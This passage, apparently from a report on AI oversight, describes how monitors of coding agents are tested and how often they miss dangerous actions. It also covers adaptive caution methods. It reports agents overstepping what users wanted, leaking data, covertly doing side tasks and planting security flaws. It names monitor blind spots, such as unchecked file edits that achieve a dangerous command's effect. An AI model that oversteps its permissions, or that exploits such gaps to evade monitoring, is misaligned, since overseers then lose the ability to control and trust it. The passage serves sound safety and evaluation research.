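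Anthropic measured this model's miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex mainly on synthetic cases, because ordinary use contains too few dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent could touch.

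| Overseer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Ji and colleagues' vague requests | 81% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
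| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks hidden in text the agent reads | 0.7% |

The tests of Claude Code used more than one version of auto mode, so they aren't a clean comparison. Even so, a single "miss rate" for either overseer would mean little. The 17% is the most realistic of Anthropic's figures, but with only 52 cases the upper bound is about 28%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Actions for which the user's consent is unclear are therefore worth testing further.

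Among such actions, Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of those that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the model never checked. Of the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Anthropic had treated file edits as low-risk, but an agent could use them to achieve the same effect as a dangerous command.

A company therefore has to test the whole system, including the rules that decide what the overseer sees. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system, had covered only one key component of the company's monitoring. Anthropic also used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn,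 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test a monitor's coverage separately from its ability to detect misbehaviour.

### When the cases or the models change

An upper bound holds only for cases drawn the same way as the test cases, so random sampling gives little protection against a worker that can place its errors where the overseer is weak.

Adversarial tests are a better guide to that risk. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic misbehaviour and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the model. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, and a cleverer attacker could push the rate higher. Trębacz and colleagues say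 that Auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act in ways the reviewer doesn't check.

Updating the worker can change the overseer's miss rate even if the overseer stays the same. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's code reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Its catch rate also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less time to reason.

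Changing the overseer's instructions also counts as an update. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that a grader of computer-science exams could start marking far too harshly, and that testing with a single prompt did not reveal this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists other known weaknesses of model judges, such as a preference for long answers.

After any such change, the company should treat its old bounds as out of date until it has retested the overseer. A short retest can catch a large drop in performance. If the miss rate in a class has risen to 10%, a test with 29 known errors from that class has a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss.

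Some of these errors should be elementary, such as a miscounted chart or a total that doesn't add up. These easy control items, which an adaptive test would leave out, show whether the overseer still has basic skills. The company can also slip them into daily work to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention. It needs to keep writing new ones, because a fixed set may end up in a later model's training data. Catching these errors is weak evidence that an overseer can catch harder ones, so the easy items can't replace the rest of the test.

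### What to do with a person-fit flag

When a person-fit statistic flags a candidate, the company should test it further on the kinds of items where its results were unexpected. Rejecting it outright would be a mistake, because the flag may be false, and even a real gap may be in work that the company can route elsewhere.

The tester starts by reading the items that contributed most to the statistic, to rule out wrong answer keys and cut-off responses. If several genuine failures have something in common, such as counting objects in charts, the tester writes new items of that kind. Reusing the old items would exaggerate the weakness, because the tester picked them for being failures.

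Suppose the overseer then misses 10 of 100 new errors in charts. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 16%, above the 10% limit for costly work in the earlier example, so a person should check charts whenever a miss would be that expensive. If the overseer catches all 100, the bound is 3% and the company can delegate charts despite the flag.

### Adjusting caution as results come in

A company can also adjust how much it delegates in response to mistakes it discovers. Overman and Bayati (2026) do this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* with conformal decision theory, which controls a long-run error rate without assuming that cases arrive at random.

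In their method, an agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker than the agent, score every action. The penalty for an action, Δ, adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the fallback. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own rating of the action and λ is the weight on the overseers' concerns. After each action, it updates the weight:

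new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.3, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one fully harmful one, so the rate of harm settles at around one in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average harm is at most

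α + (K + 1)/T,

where K is the distance from the starting λ to the level at which the system always chooses the fallback, divided by η. If K is 10, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about 0.1 after 10,000. Unlike the sampling bound, this one holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. It does require a fallback that never causes harm, overseers that score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and accurate information about the harm each action caused.

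A test of the method used 300 real software problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each. Half the time, the most thorough patch came from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The quickest patch served as the fallback. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project.

| Method | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
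|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker overseers kept the rate of flawed patches close to the target, but with a target of 5%, the system solved only 2.3 points more problems than it would have by always taking the quickest patch. The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game, where a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the score. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2%, probably because 100 steps were too few for the second term to become negligible.

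Silent misses are a serious problem for this method. The proof allows for delayed reports of harm and for random errors that average out, but undiscovered harm always pushes λ in the same direction. If people discover only half of the harmful actions, the system keeps the discovered rate near 5% while the true rate can be 10%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable labels are often sparse and that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The bound is also an average over all the work, so the harm could be concentrated in the class where errors are most serious unless ℓ reflects the severity of each error.

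### What if nobody can list the classes in advance?

Deciding by class seems to require a list of the ways an overseer can fail, but the most worrying failures are the ones nobody thought to list. Even a good list may not separate easy cases from hard ones, because a model that fails one elementary prompt usually solves close variants of it.

The list doesn't have to be complete if every case outside the tested classes goes to the alternative check. The company can also sort work by consequences, because people often know how much harm a mistake would do even when they can't predict how it would happen. Anthropic, for example, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These precautions fail when a dangerous case looks like a harmless one, as the file edits in Claude Code did.

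Data can reveal some classes of error afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a statistical model that estimates how a grader's scores depend on features of the answer, such as its length. Random audits of approved work can also reveal kinds of error that nobody had considered, if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

Another approach routes each case by the overseer's confidence rather than by class. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has a cheap model judge which of two answers people would prefer, and passes the case to a stronger model when the cheap one's confidence is low. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee is for average agreement with people, who may be wrong themselves, and it does not protect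 against a particular blind spot where the overseer is confidently wrong.

For some tasks, the structure of the work guarantees a minimum chance of catching an error in each individual claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation* gives the example of a conference schedule that has to satisfy J requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a faulty schedule, however the worker produced it and whatever kind of mistake it contains. But if the schedule fails only one of 20 requirements, the organiser would have to check 19 of them for a 95% chance of finding the fault.
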